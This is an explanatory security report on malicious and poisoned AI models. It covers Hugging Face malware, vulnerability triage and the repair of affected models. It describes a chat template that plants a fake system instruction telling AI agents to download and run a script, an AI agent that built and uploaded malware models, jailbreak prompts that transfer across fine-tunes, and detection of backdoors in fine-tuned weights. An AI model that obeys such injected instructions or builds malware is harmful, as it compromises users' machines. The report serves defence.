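*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. On 26 November 2026, the scan found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. According to ThreatRoundup, the scan covered 572,184 chat templates, and the five models came from two accounts.

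One account, Mir2k, published two models with a combined 1,946 downloads. Each file had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part that GGUF runtimes never read. The program can steal passwords, record keystrokes and give an attacker control of the computer, but it does nothing while it sits in the file. The attacker also changed the chat template so that the model would begin each reply with a command. A user who copied that command into Windows would unpack and start the program.

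Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November and uploaded the models with clean templates, then replaced the templates with malicious ones on 26 November. Models downloaded before then contained the hidden program but not the text that would trick users into starting it, so checking only their templates would have missed the program. Pinning a model to an early commit would have kept out the malicious template but not the program.

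The other account, timdedid, published three models with 482 downloads between them. Their template checked the user's message for the words "What is" and, if it found them, added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the user had allowed the agent to run commands.

Loading any of the five models did no harm by itself, and Düzgün acknowledges that one person may have downloaded a file several times. The number of people affected is therefore probably well below 2,428, despite the word "victims" in Düzgün's title.

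Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag these files. Düzgün has released a free tool that checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and hidden data, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights.

### Malicious repositories from an AI agent

Two days before malspark's scan, JFrog researchers found an AI agent publishing malicious models on Hugging Face, as ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports. The agent was ARTEX, an offensive security tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog is highly confident that ARTEX built, uploaded and tested the models, but does not know who was directing it.

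The first model was presented as a version of Meta's Llama. Its repository contained code that would steal passwords and keys from the server loading the model if the user had turned on the trust setting. The files also contained two malicious pickles and a malicious chat template. PyTorch's default mode blocks the pickles, and the Transformers library blocks the template by running it in a restricted environment. Some inference servers run templates without this restriction.

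The malicious code first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the agent's own machine. It sent the agent's OpenAI key and database password to a repository on Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them. Five hours later the same account published a second model, which contained malicious code but no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning for it, and a scanner that looks for dangerous pickles has nothing to examine in such a repository.

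Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Two held the malicious models, nine tested how a loader handles malformed files, and two were for collecting stolen data. Those last two were empty when JFrog looked, so no victim is known. The fast response is encouraging, but the agent needed only a few hours to try a second design, and a more careful operator would not have left such an obvious trail.

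### What a count of five does and does not show

Five bad templates among 572,184 is fewer than one in 100,000, so a chat model picked at random is very unlikely to have this problem. This evidence is useful because malspark tried to cover the whole hub rather than a sample.

The count is much weaker evidence of the hub's overall safety. It covers only GGUF files that were public on one day and contained something malspark's rules could detect. It leaves out dangerous pickle files, code in repositories, poisoned weights and everything Hugging Face had already removed. The two malicious models JFrog found were no longer on the hub by then.

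One earlier case was far larger. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a script in the repository that fetched password-stealing malware when a Windows user ran it. The repository was among the most popular on the hub and had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

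Attackers can also use a hub without publishing a model. Hugging Face hosts small web applications called Spaces, and The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 of them to advertise fake cheats for computer games. At least one of the cheat installers contained malware. A scan of model files would not count these Spaces.

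Published counts of bad models differ enormously because they measure different things.

| Count | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | GGUF models with a malicious template that were online on 26 November 2026 (Düzgün) |
| 21 | Pickle files in recent, popular repositories that Hugging Face labelled "unsafe", all apparently harmless (Qin and colleagues) |
| 91 | Malicious models that earlier researchers found by watching Hugging Face for three months (cited by Digregorio and colleagues) |
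| 16,977 | Models in Protect AI's database of flagged models in January 2026 (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| 51,700 | Models in which Protect AI had found an "unsafe or suspicious" issue by April 2025 (cited by Digregorio and colleagues) |

The small numbers mostly count models shown to be malicious, while the two largest count models that an automatic scanner flagged as potentially dangerous.

### Where 16,977 flagged models turn up

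Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs that anyone used the 16,977 models in Protect AI's database. They searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name and recorded which of the matching repositories also produced software packages. On Hugging Face, they used base-model tags to find derivatives and searched the code of Spaces for the models' names.

The most widely used model, apart from those meant for testing, was lxyuan/distilbert-student, the real sentiment classifier that resembles ticket-tone. It appeared in all four places.

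| Place | All flagged models | lxyuan/distilbert-student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public code | 3,757 models, in 5,040 repositories | 449 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 models, linked to 185 packages | Container images from five repositories |
| Derivatives | 136 models, with 419 derivatives | 24 derivatives |
| Hosted applications | 657 models, in 1,239 Spaces | 82 Spaces |

More than three quarters of the flagged models did not appear in any public code the search could find. The rest had 21,313 separate references in total. These figures are only a rough proxy for exposure, based on public code.

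About half of the 419 derivatives came from four models. One YOLO model had 100, and three other models, including the sentiment classifier, had 50, 32 and 24. The 419 derivatives had 22,963 downloads in total, and just over half of those were for derivatives of the sentiment classifier. Only 43 of the 419 were themselves flagged. For the sentiment classifier, at least, this is weak evidence that the others are safe, because nobody had scanned most of its derivatives.

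### One classifier in four places

Some well-established projects refer to the sentiment classifier in their code repositories. One is Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating office tasks, which names the classifier in its Hugging Face plug-in. The project also publishes container images made from this code. Nguyen and colleagues see this as evidence that the model is spreading into production software.

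The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The plug-in is written in TypeScript, and pickle is a Python format, so the plug-in probably runs the classifier on Hugging Face's servers. If so, a company that installs the container image gets the model's name but never loads the model file.

The 82 Spaces are a more direct concern, because some of them load the model in Python on Hugging Face's servers. Nguyen and colleagues call this a plausible route for an attack but do not report that anyone has used it.

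Only four of the 24 derivatives had moved to safetensors, and the other 20 kept the older format. Those 20 do not necessarily contain the same suspicious instructions, because fine-tuning software normally loads the parent's weights and writes a new file, which usually leaves behind any code hidden in the parent's file. But that code could have run on the computer of anyone who fine-tuned the model, and an attacker who controlled such a computer could put new code in the derivative.

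If a database flags ticket-tone's parent, the kitchen-appliance company needs to know whether its own ticket-tone file is still a pickle, what that file imports and which program loads it. The company can't learn any of this from the flag on the parent.

### How programs load flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues also examined whether developers take precautions when they use flagged models. They collected 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 code repositories. In each file, they replaced the flagged model's name with the same marker and graphed how the program passed the name along. An algorithm found 809 recurring shapes in these graphs, and 195 remained after those that were part of a larger shape were removed. The remaining shapes fell into four patterns.

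| Pattern | What the program does with the model's name | Highest number of occurrences in one framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct usage | Passes it straight to a function that downloads or loads the model | 121 |
| Local propagation | Stores it in a variable first, or uses it to build a file path | 115 |
| Method propagation | Passes it through a function that the developers wrote | 5 |
| Condition-guarded propagation | Uses it only if some condition holds | 34 |

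The patterns matter for anyone who searches code for a bad model. In direct usage, the name and the loading function are on the same line. In the others, the line that loads the model may contain only a variable called `path`, and a search tool has to follow the variable back to its source. This simplified example combines two of the patterns:

```python
MODEL = "someone/sentiment-model"
path = hf_hub_download(repo_id=MODEL, filename="model.bin")
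if not already_loaded:
    weights = torch.load(path, weights_only=False)
```

The condition in the third line only avoids loading the model twice. Nguyen and colleagues found the same throughout. Programs checked whether a file was already on the computer or which model the user had chosen, but none of the recurring patterns included a check of the file's hash, signature or origin. A safer version would look like this:

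```python
path = hf_hub_download(repo_id=MODEL, filename="model.bin",
                       revision=COMMIT)
if sha256_of(path) != EXPECTED_HASH:
    raise ValueError("This is not the file we examined")
weights = torch.load(path, weights_only=True)
```

`sha256_of` stands for a short function that computes the file's hash. The program requests one exact commit, stops if the file's hash doesn't match the expected value, and otherwise loads the file with the restricted loader.

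Checks probably are missing, but the method would overstate how often. The algorithm kept only the 50 most frequent shapes for each framework, so it would miss checks that a few careful projects had written in their own way. Some companies also check models before the program loads them, for example when copying them to internal storage, and the program's code would not show this.

### Whether the unsafe file would actually load

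A reference to a flagged file is dangerous only if the program loads the file in a way that triggers the flaw. For 289 of the models, Nguyen and colleagues checked the type of flaw against how programs loaded the model. They found 554 relevant places in the code and judged that 553 met the conditions for the flaw. In 533 of these, the risk was hidden code in a pickle file. The loading function had no safeguard in 272 of those cases, and in the other 261 the developers had left out or switched off an available safeguard. Separately, 48 places turned on the setting that trusts a repository's code.

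The 261 cases include developers who switched off PyTorch's restricted mode, which is risky, and developers who left out the setting. PyTorch 2.6 and later use restricted mode when the setting is left out, so some of the 261 cases are probably safe on an up-to-date computer. Many computers are not up to date, however. Digregorio and colleagues found that 2023 versions of Keras still had far more downloads than most of the newer releases with security fixes.

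Three further problems limit what the larger figures show. The first is that the flags may be wrong. Protect AI's database records what a scanner flagged as potentially dangerous, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check whether each file was malicious. Qin and colleagues found false alarms with other scanners, so many of the 16,977 may be harmless.

Some references are to models that exist only for testing. The most referenced flagged model was a tiny image generator with random weights, which Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. It accounted for 976 references in 350 repositories, or about 5% of all references. Nguyen and colleagues excluded test files when they studied loading patterns, but not when they counted repositories.

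Finally, a program may name a model without loading its file. The name may be in a list of options that nobody chooses, or in a plug-in like the one in Activepieces. The same is true of the 185 packages, because a package may not include the part of its repository that mentions the model.

Other errors make the count too low. The search missed private code, programs that build the model's name at runtime, and models from other hubs. It also missed poisoned weights, which the scanner does not detect. Nguyen and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound on exposure. That is fair for the number of projects that mention flagged models, but the number at real risk could be much lower than their figures.

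### Bringing the warning to the person who loads the model

Tools can warn developers about Python packages with known flaws, but Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models. A warning about a model appears only on the model's page, and a program that downloads the model by name never displays that page.

One proposal is to put a security warning in the function that downloads a model. Programs built on Keras, TensorFlow, YOLO and several other frameworks often fetch their models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so a warning there would reach many projects. A company could also require someone's approval before the download goes ahead.

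This is a good idea if the flags are accurate enough. With a false-alarm rate like PickleScan's, developers would see so many warnings about harmless models that they would learn to ignore them. A scanner closer to DITTO's reported accuracy would make the proposal much more practical. The warning would also need to name the exact file and commit.

The kitchen-appliance company can do this itself without waiting for the hub. It can restrict its servers to fetching models from its own storage. Before adding a model to that storage, people would have to search for flags on the model and its ancestors, scan every file, and read any code and chat template. For ticket-tone, somebody would load the pickle once with the restricted loader on an isolated machine and save the weights as safetensors. If the loader rejected the file, a person would have to find out why before anyone used it.

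## Deciding which known flaws matter

Most warnings about the support assistant will concern its packages, because public databases cover packages far better than models. The number of warnings is growing quickly. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). That is more than 300 a day. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

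Only some of these flaws affect any one company, and attackers use only a small share of them. For each publicly recorded flaw, the company has to decide whether to fix it now in a particular system, leave it for the next routine update, or do nothing.

### How often attackers use a known flaw

VulnCheck usually puts the share of flaws that are exploited at about 1.4%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains the calculation. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited. It divided this number by the number of CVE records published in the same six months, which must have been about 35,000. Many of the 495 were older flaws, so 1.4% is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. VulnCheck added about 200 flaws within 31 days of their publication, equal to about 0.6% of the half-year's records. It will add more later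 because exploitation often starts months or years after publication.

The reported share of flaws that are exploited also varies by source. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 422 of 2025's new flaws, according to *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* (CyberScoop). Google's threat researchers counted 127 exploited flaws for the same year (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

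Flaws in AI components may not be exploited at the average rate. A third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list for early 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. Another 28, or 5.7%, were in AI products. By Maugeri's count, AI accounts for only about 1.6% of CVE records, which would make AI flaws more than three times as likely as others to be exploited. Trend Micro's broader count puts the share at about 4.4% for 2025, which would make AI flaws only slightly more likely to be exploited. The periods and definitions differ too much for either comparison to be a proper estimate, but neither suggests that AI components are safer than average.

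### Matching a record to an installation

Scanners match vulnerability records to components by name and version range. CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library, shows how this matching can go wrong. The flaw let a malicious model run code on the computer that loaded it, even when the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security found the flaw and announced it on 4 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

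Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* gives three conditions for an attack:

- The computer has a version of Transformers from 4.56.0 up to, but not including, 5.3.0.
- It also has an optional package called `kernels`.
- Someone loads a model whose configuration file contains a malicious setting.

The public records are less precise. The CVE record covers every version before 5.3.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026), the Python community's advisory, lists more than 200 affected releases, only 17 of which are 4.56.0 or later. Pluto Security is more convincing on this point because it identifies the code change that introduced the flaw. A scanner that relies on the public records will therefore raise false alarms about older versions.

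A version range also can't express the condition about `kernels`. While the flaw was open, users downloaded the affected versions about 232 million times and `kernels` about 1.7 million times. Downloads are a poor measure of installations, but most copies of the affected versions probably did not meet that condition. Those that did were often on GPU servers, which tend to hold valuable credentials.

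Poor identifiers can also make a scanner miss a flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* lists the affected product as a Git repository, not as the PyPI package. A scanner searching by the package's PURL would miss this entry, although it would find the separate Python advisory. If the inventory has no version number, the scanner must either report every flaw in the package's history or report none.

Version numbers also cause errors. A tool that compares them as text will put 4.9.0 after 4.56.0, because 9 comes after 5. Some Linux distributors fix flaws in an old version without changing its main number, so a scanner may report a flaw that is no longer there.

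Suppose the kitchen-appliance company uses Transformers in two parts of its support assistant and in a test job that downloads promising chat models from the hub and compares them with the assistant's current model.

| Installation | Transformers version | Has `kernels`? | Models it loads | Within the official range? | Meets all three conditions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application | 4.51.3 | No | The small classifier | Yes | No |
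| Inference server | 4.57.3 | Yes | A chat model from the company's own storage, whose configuration file somebody has checked for the malicious setting | Yes | No, as long as the model stays the same |
| Test job | 5.2.0 | Yes | New models from the hub | Yes | Yes, if one of the models is malicious |

The scanner reports all three as affected. Only the test job needs urgent attention, and it is the one that no customer ever uses.

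### Severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 to 8.9 is "high", and 9.0 or more is "critical". GCVE (2026), a database that combines several sources on each flaw, lists a score of 7.8 for the Transformers flaw.

The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, and each answer has a number. In version 3 of CVSS, when the damage stays within the part that has the flaw, the calculation is

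`score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place`

with a maximum of 10. The Transformers flaw can completely compromise the confidentiality, integrity and availability of whatever the program can reach, which gives the highest possible impact in this formula, 5.873. Exploitability is

`8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835`

The 0.55 means the attack is "local", the 0.77 means it is not complicated, the 0.85 means the attacker needs no account on the machine, and the 0.62 means a user has to act, in this case by loading the model. The total is 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8.

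These answers involve judgement. The malicious model arrives over the internet, so a scorer could reasonably choose "network" instead of "local". That would replace 0.55 with 0.85 and raise the score to 8.8. Pluto Security proposed 9.6, and Hugging Face lowered it to 7.8. A similar PyTorch flaw from 2025, which let a model file run code despite the restricted loading mode, scored 9.8 because the NVD's analysts answered "network" and "no user action". A company that dealt only with critical flaws would have fixed the PyTorch flaw and ignored this one, even though both attacks begin when somebody loads a stranger's model.

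AI-written reports add to the uncertainty. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said they can exaggerate severity, especially when someone asks a language model directly for a score. Models may do better when asked the CVSS questions one at a time.

Even a perfectly accurate CVSS base score would describe the flaw only in general. It would not reflect whether the company's test job holds an important password, or whether an attacker could combine the flaw with another one.

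### Likelihood and known attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 2 September 2026, its estimate for the Transformers flaw was 0.479%, higher than its estimates for about 40% of all scored flaws.

The estimate covers attacks anywhere in the world, so it is not the chance that someone will attack this company. It also says nothing about the damage. And small probabilities add up: if a company ignores 100 flaws with this score, and attacks on them are independent, the chance that someone exploits at least one of them within 30 days is

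`1 − (1 − 0.00479)^100 = 38%`

EPSS is trained on detected attacks, so it may underestimate the likelihood of attacks through model files. These attacks happen inside a routine download, which makes them hard for network sensors to detect.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. An entry is a strong reason to act, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of safety. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against these computers, and CISA had added only 12 of the 61 to its catalogue. Two of the flaws VulnCheck observed were in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications. Attackers used them to steal credentials, probably for AI services, and neither was in CISA's catalogue when Garrity wrote.

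CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) directs US federal civilian agencies to prioritize flaws using four factors: whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). When all four indicate the greatest danger, agencies have three days to fix the flaw, according to Smith's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026).

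CISA publishes its assessments of many flaws, so companies can use them too. In May 2026 it recorded no known exploitation of the Transformers flaw and judged that an attacker could not automate the attack. It rated the technical impact as total, which was the only one of the three findings that suggested the flaw needed a closer look.

### Reachability and VEX

A flaw is reachable if an attacker can get the system to run the flawed code with input that triggers it. A tool can check part of this by building a graph of which functions call which, then searching for a path from the program's entry points to the flawed function. It can also record which functions the program uses as it runs.

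Both methods can miss a path. Python programs often choose which function to call while they are running, so the graph may omit the call. Watching the program shows only what runs during the observation, so it may miss a function that runs once a month. The risk also depends on the input. The inference server and the test job can both run the flawed part of Transformers, but only the test job loads configuration files that nobody at the company has checked.

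Suppliers can share their conclusions through VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange. A VEX statement is a machine-readable claim about one flaw in one product, with one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" statement should include a reason. For the inference server, a simplified one would be:

```json
{
  "vulnerability": "CVE-2026-4372",
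  "product": "support-inference-server@2026.48",
  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification": "vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary"
}
```

The statement lets a scanner hide the match without anyone repeating the investigation, but it is true only while the server keeps loading the same checked model. If the operations team switches models, somebody must review the statement, even if the server's version number hasn't changed. The company should therefore record the model's hash with the statement.

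A supplier's statement also covers only the supplier's own product. Red Hat's VEX data on the Transformers flaw lists one product as "known not affected". This helps customers who run that product, but a company that installed Transformers from PyPI can't conclude anything from it.

### From 1,200 matches to 120

Suppose a scanner finds 1,200 matches across the company's twelve systems and its build and test machines. The numbers are invented, but the order of the steps would suit most companies. Six of the matches are for the Transformers flaw, because the scanner reports both the CVE record and the Python advisory for each of the three installations.

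| Step | Matches removed | Matches left | Transformers matches left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start with the scanner's report | – | 1,200 | 6 |
| Merge records of the same flaw in the same installation | 310 | 890 | 3 |
| Remove matches with the wrong product or version | 140 | 750 | 2 |
| Apply suppliers' VEX statements | 90 | 660 | 2 |
| Remove flaws that an attacker cannot reach | 540 | 120 | 1 |

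The version check removes the application, and the reachability check removes the inference server. The test job stays, as does any match that neither a tool nor a reviewer can settle.

The company then sorts the remaining 120 by urgency. Four involve flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and the company fixes those immediately. Another sixteen would give an attacker full control of a machine or access to valuable credentials, so it fixes them within a week. The test job is in this group because it can read the key to the company's model storage. The company leaves the other 100 for the next routine update, starting with the highest EPSS scores.

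Suppose that someone tries to save time by first removing every match with an EPSS score below 1%. This removes 1,080 matches and also leaves 120, but many of the remaining flaws are in code that no attacker can reach. All six Transformers matches are gone, so nobody will investigate the test job. Keeping only flaws with critical CVSS scores, or only those with known exploitation, would hide it too.

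A scan limited to products customers use would fail less obviously. It would find the application and the inference server, and the company would correctly decide that neither was at urgent risk. The company would then mark the Transformers flaw as dealt with, without ever having checked the test job.

EPSS and CVSS are therefore better for deciding what to fix first than for deciding what to ignore. When the company removes a match, it should record the reason and the facts behind it, so that it can restore the match if it adopts a new model, changes a setting or learns of a reported attack.

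### Ranking flaws or simply fixing them

Speakers at the July forum disagreed about how much of this sorting is worthwhile. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence argued that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers use. Because nobody can give every flaw equal attention, he would rank them by evidence of real attacks. Ray Carney of Tenable also wanted more context, including whether attackers can reach the flaw in a particular company's systems. Abdullahi (2026) takes a similar view in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* and would also consider the likely effect on the business.

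Chris Nims of Capital One said that engineers can take longer to decide whether a flaw is exploitable than to fix it. Nims favors automating fixes, partly with AI, and releasing software often enough that the fixes reach customers quickly.

Much of this disagreement comes down to the cost of a fix. Let `i` be the hours an investigation takes, `f` the hours a fix takes, and `p` the probability that the investigation will show the fix to be unnecessary. Fixing straight away costs `f` hours. Investigating first costs `i + (1 − p) × f` on average, so it saves time only if

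`i < p × f`

Upgrading the test job from Transformers 5.2.0 to 5.3.0 might take an hour, including tests, so spending two hours investigating whether the upgrade is necessary cannot save time. Upgrading the application from 4.51.3 crosses a major version and might take 40 hours of changes and testing. If there is an 80% chance that this upgrade is unnecessary, a two-hour investigation would avoid 32 hours of work on average, for a net saving of 30 hours.

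The timing of the Transformers flaw supports Nims. Hugging Face released the repaired version on 4 March 2026, but the CVE record did not appear until 24 May, 81 days later. During that time, no ranking based on CVE records could have included the flaw. The release notes mentioned a security fix in one line among routine changes. A company that kept Transformers up to date would have had the fix before it knew about the flaw.

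Garrity's figures support a mixture of the two approaches. For flaws that joined VulnCheck's list in early 2026, the median time between publication and known exploitation was 80 days, so monthly updates would often come before the attacks. But they would come too late for the 23% of these flaws that attackers had already exploited by the day of publication. The company could update routinely where that takes little work, update ahead of schedule when attacks are known, and save its investigations for upgrades that take a lot of work, such as the application's. Routine updates should not be installed within minutes of a release, given what happened to people who installed LiteLLM's newest version in March.

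### When the warning concerns a model

These methods help little when the warning is about a model. EPSS and KEV both depend on CVE identifiers, and a flagged or poisoned model seldom has one. One could calculate a CVSS score for ticket-tone, the assistant's small classifier, but the score would depend mostly on whether the program that loads it uses the restricted loader.

Reachability is no easier to apply to poisoned weights, because a typical language model uses most or all of its weights for every answer, whereas an ordinary program has functions that a particular user never runs. The poisoning matters if its trigger can appear in the input. For example, if the trigger is the name of an oven the company sells, customers will enter it by accident.

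A company can replace the scores with questions about the evidence, its own copy of the model, and how it uses the model's output.

| Question | A flag on ticket-tone's pickle file | A report that the chat model's base is poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How good is the evidence? | Did a person confirm malicious code, or did a scanner only find a suspicious function? | Has anyone else reproduced the behaviour? |
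| Does it concern the company's copy? | Compare the commit and the file hash | Check the declared and inferred ancestors |
| Can the harm happen here? | Find out how each program loads the file | Try the reported trigger on the quantised model |
| How bad would it be? | List the credentials that the loading program can read | Work out what customers, or other programs, do with the answers |

The company can estimate its own risk by trying the trigger. Suppose staff ask the chat model about the oven 300 times, in words typical of real customers, and it never gives the fraudster's telephone number. They can then be about 95% confident that the fraudster's number would appear in fewer than 1% of such answers, using the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. But if 2,000 customers a month ask about that oven, up to 20 a month could still get the fraudster's number.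 The test also covers only the trigger in the report, and whoever poisoned the model may have planted others.

The company therefore needs a stricter default for models than for packages. It can often delay updating a package by showing that the flawed code never runs. After a credible report that a model is poisoned, however, it usually cannot show that its copy is clean, so it should treat the copy as affected unless a wrong answer would do little harm. A wrong recipe suggestion might do little harm, but a wrong telephone number would do more if customers call it ready to give their bank details.

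## Fixing, replacing or withdrawing an affected part

Once the company decides that a flaw matters, the repair depends on the kind of part. A library usually has a newer version without the flaw, but a model rarely does. The company also has no copy of the hosted model on its own servers to repair.

| Part | Usual remedy | What people tend to forget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Library | Install a fixed version and rebuild | Old copies that are still running, and stolen keys |
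| Unsafe model file | Save the weights in a format that holds only numbers | Copies in caches and container images |
| Bad base model | Retrain from a clean base, or stop using the model | Derivatives, and text that the model wrote |
| Hosted model | Switch to another version or provider | Testing the provider's own repair |

### Repairing a library

For an ordinary flaw in the gateway library, the company would take these steps:

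1. Choose a version that fixes the flaw and has no reports of malware.
2. Pin that version by its hash.
3. Rebuild every system that includes the library.
4. Replace any credentials that an attacker could have reached through the flaw.
5. Check which version the running systems are using.

Pinning by hash is stricter than pinning by version number. If the library were LiteLLM, the line in the project's list of packages would look like this:

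```
litellm==1.83.7 --hash=sha256:<hash of the examined file>
```

The company then runs Python's installer with the `--require-hashes` option, which rejects any package, including a transitive dependency, whose hash is missing from the list or doesn't match. An upgrade therefore can't add a new dependency unnoticed.

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* also recommends comparing important packages with their public source code, which would have exposed the malware in LiteLLM's March releases. Doing this for hundreds of packages would take too long, but it is reasonable for a gateway that holds valuable keys. The article also suggests a private mirror, an internal copy of the registry that serves only approved versions and lets the company block a bad version for all its builds at once.

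The last step matters because a running Python program keeps the old code in memory. If someone upgrades the package without restarting the program, a disk scan shows the fixed version while customers are still using the flawed one.

A malicious release needs a different order of work. The malware in LiteLLM installed itself as a background service and tried to spread to other machines, so upgrading the package would not have removed it. The company should disconnect an infected machine, replace it with one built from a clean image, and only then change the credentials, because malware that is still running can steal the new ones too.

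Changing a credential means creating a new one, switching every program to it and cancelling the old one. LiteLLM's October compromise began with a key that the team had marked for cancellation but never cancelled. The company can avoid that mistake by trying each old key to confirm that it no longer works.

### Replacing an unsafe model file

Suppose a researcher confirms that the pickle file of ticket-tone, the small classifier, contains code that steals passwords. The company first has to find out whether any program loaded the file without the restricted loader. If one did, the machine it ran on needs the same treatment as a machine with a malicious package.

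Next, the company quarantines the file by moving it to storage that no server can read and blocking its hash and repository name. It should keep one copy as evidence. It then looks for a safe version of the model. The publisher may offer one in the safetensors format, or an earlier commit may predate the malicious code. Otherwise, someone can try to convert the file with the restricted loader on a temporary machine with no network connection or credentials.

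Conversion makes the most sense when a scanner has flagged a file that is probably harmless. If the publisher deliberately hid malware in the file, the company should not trust the weights either and should choose another classifier. If somebody else took over the publisher's account, the weights from before the takeover may be fine.

The hardest part is finding the other copies of the bad file. Hugging Face's download tool keeps a cache on each machine and names large files after their SHA-256 hashes, so a short script can search for the file by name. Container images are more awkward because deleting a file in a later layer hides it but leaves it in the earlier one, so the company has to rebuild the image without the file. Laptops and backups may also hold copies.

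The company should also check any models it has fine-tuned from the classifier, and the machines that made them.

### Why models have no ordinary patch

A software patch can correct a few lines of code without changing the rest. But retraining a model to stop giving out a fraudster's telephone number may also change its answers about dishwashers, because each of the model's weights contributes to many behaviours.

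Software fixes also reach other products more easily than model fixes do. The agent framework includes the gateway library, so a new build can pick up the repaired gateway. A derived model has its own altered copy of its parent's weights, so if the AI developer published a clean version of the chat model's base, the quantised copy on the company's server would not change.

Derived models can inherit weaknesses that nobody planted. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Zhe and colleagues (2025) used several public pretrained models to develop prompts that get past a model's restrictions, then tried the prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each model. Prompts developed on a fine-tuned model's own base model worked significantly better than those developed on unrelated models. An attacker who knows which base model a company used can therefore prepare an attack without access to the company's version.

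Ogawa and colleagues note that weaknesses pass only from a model to its derivatives. The company therefore need not withdraw a base model just because someone made a bad derivative of it.

### Detecting what fine-tuning added

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, offer a partial defence against backdoors that someone added during fine-tuning. Their method, WeightWatch, starts by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, layer by layer:

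`ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base`

A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output most. As the model runs, WeightWatch compares its internal state `a`, a long list of numbers, with each direction `u`:

`similarity = (a · u) / (|a| × |u|)`

The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. WeightWatch records the range of values that ordinary messages produce and raises an alarm when a message's value falls outside it. It can also remove the suspicious direction from the model's internal state, which pushes the answer back towards normal.

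On five models with planted backdoors, WeightWatch caught 98.7–100% of prompts containing the trigger and raised false alarms on fewer than 2% of ordinary messages. When Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the test without subtracting the base weights, detection ranged from 7% to 100% and false alarms rose to about 10%. A company that fine-tunes models should therefore keep the base model's weights, even after it stops using them.

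WeightWatch would probably not have protected the support assistant. If the backdoor is already in the base model, it largely cancels out in the subtraction. The trigger also has to be rare for WeightWatch to catch it reliably. In one of the nine test setups, WeightWatch caught only 67% of the attacks. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations. Customers mention the company's ovens every day, so WeightWatch could learn to treat the oven's name as normal.

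### Replacing a bad base model

After a credible report that the chat model's base is poisoned, the company should stop using the chat model before investigating further. The assistant can temporarily send routine questions to the hosted model, at a higher cost. The company then searches the dependency graph for other descendants of the base, following both declared and inferred arrows.

Each kind of descendant needs its own repair, starting from a clean base.

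| Descendant | Repair | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantised copy | Quantise the clean weights | Little, if the company can do it itself |
| Fine-tuned model | Repeat the fine-tuning | The company needs the original examples and settings |
| Adapter | Train it again on the clean base | The old adapter may load without an error but work badly |
| Merged model | Merge again from clean models | One of the other ingredients may share the same ancestor |
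| Model trained on the bad model's answers | Train again on other answers | Comparing weights will not reveal the connection |

If the company lacks the examples or the money to repeat the work, it should retire the model. Further training on top of the poisoned weights is cheaper but a poor substitute. Zhong and Raghunathan cite earlier research on backdoors that persisted through safety training.

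There may be a shortcut for fine-tuned models. Zhong and Raghunathan also cite research in which adding the weight changes from one model's instruction training to another model with the same architecture carried over the behaviour. In principle, the company could move its own fine-tuning to a clean base in the same way:

`W_new = W_clean + (W_fine-tuned − W_bad)`

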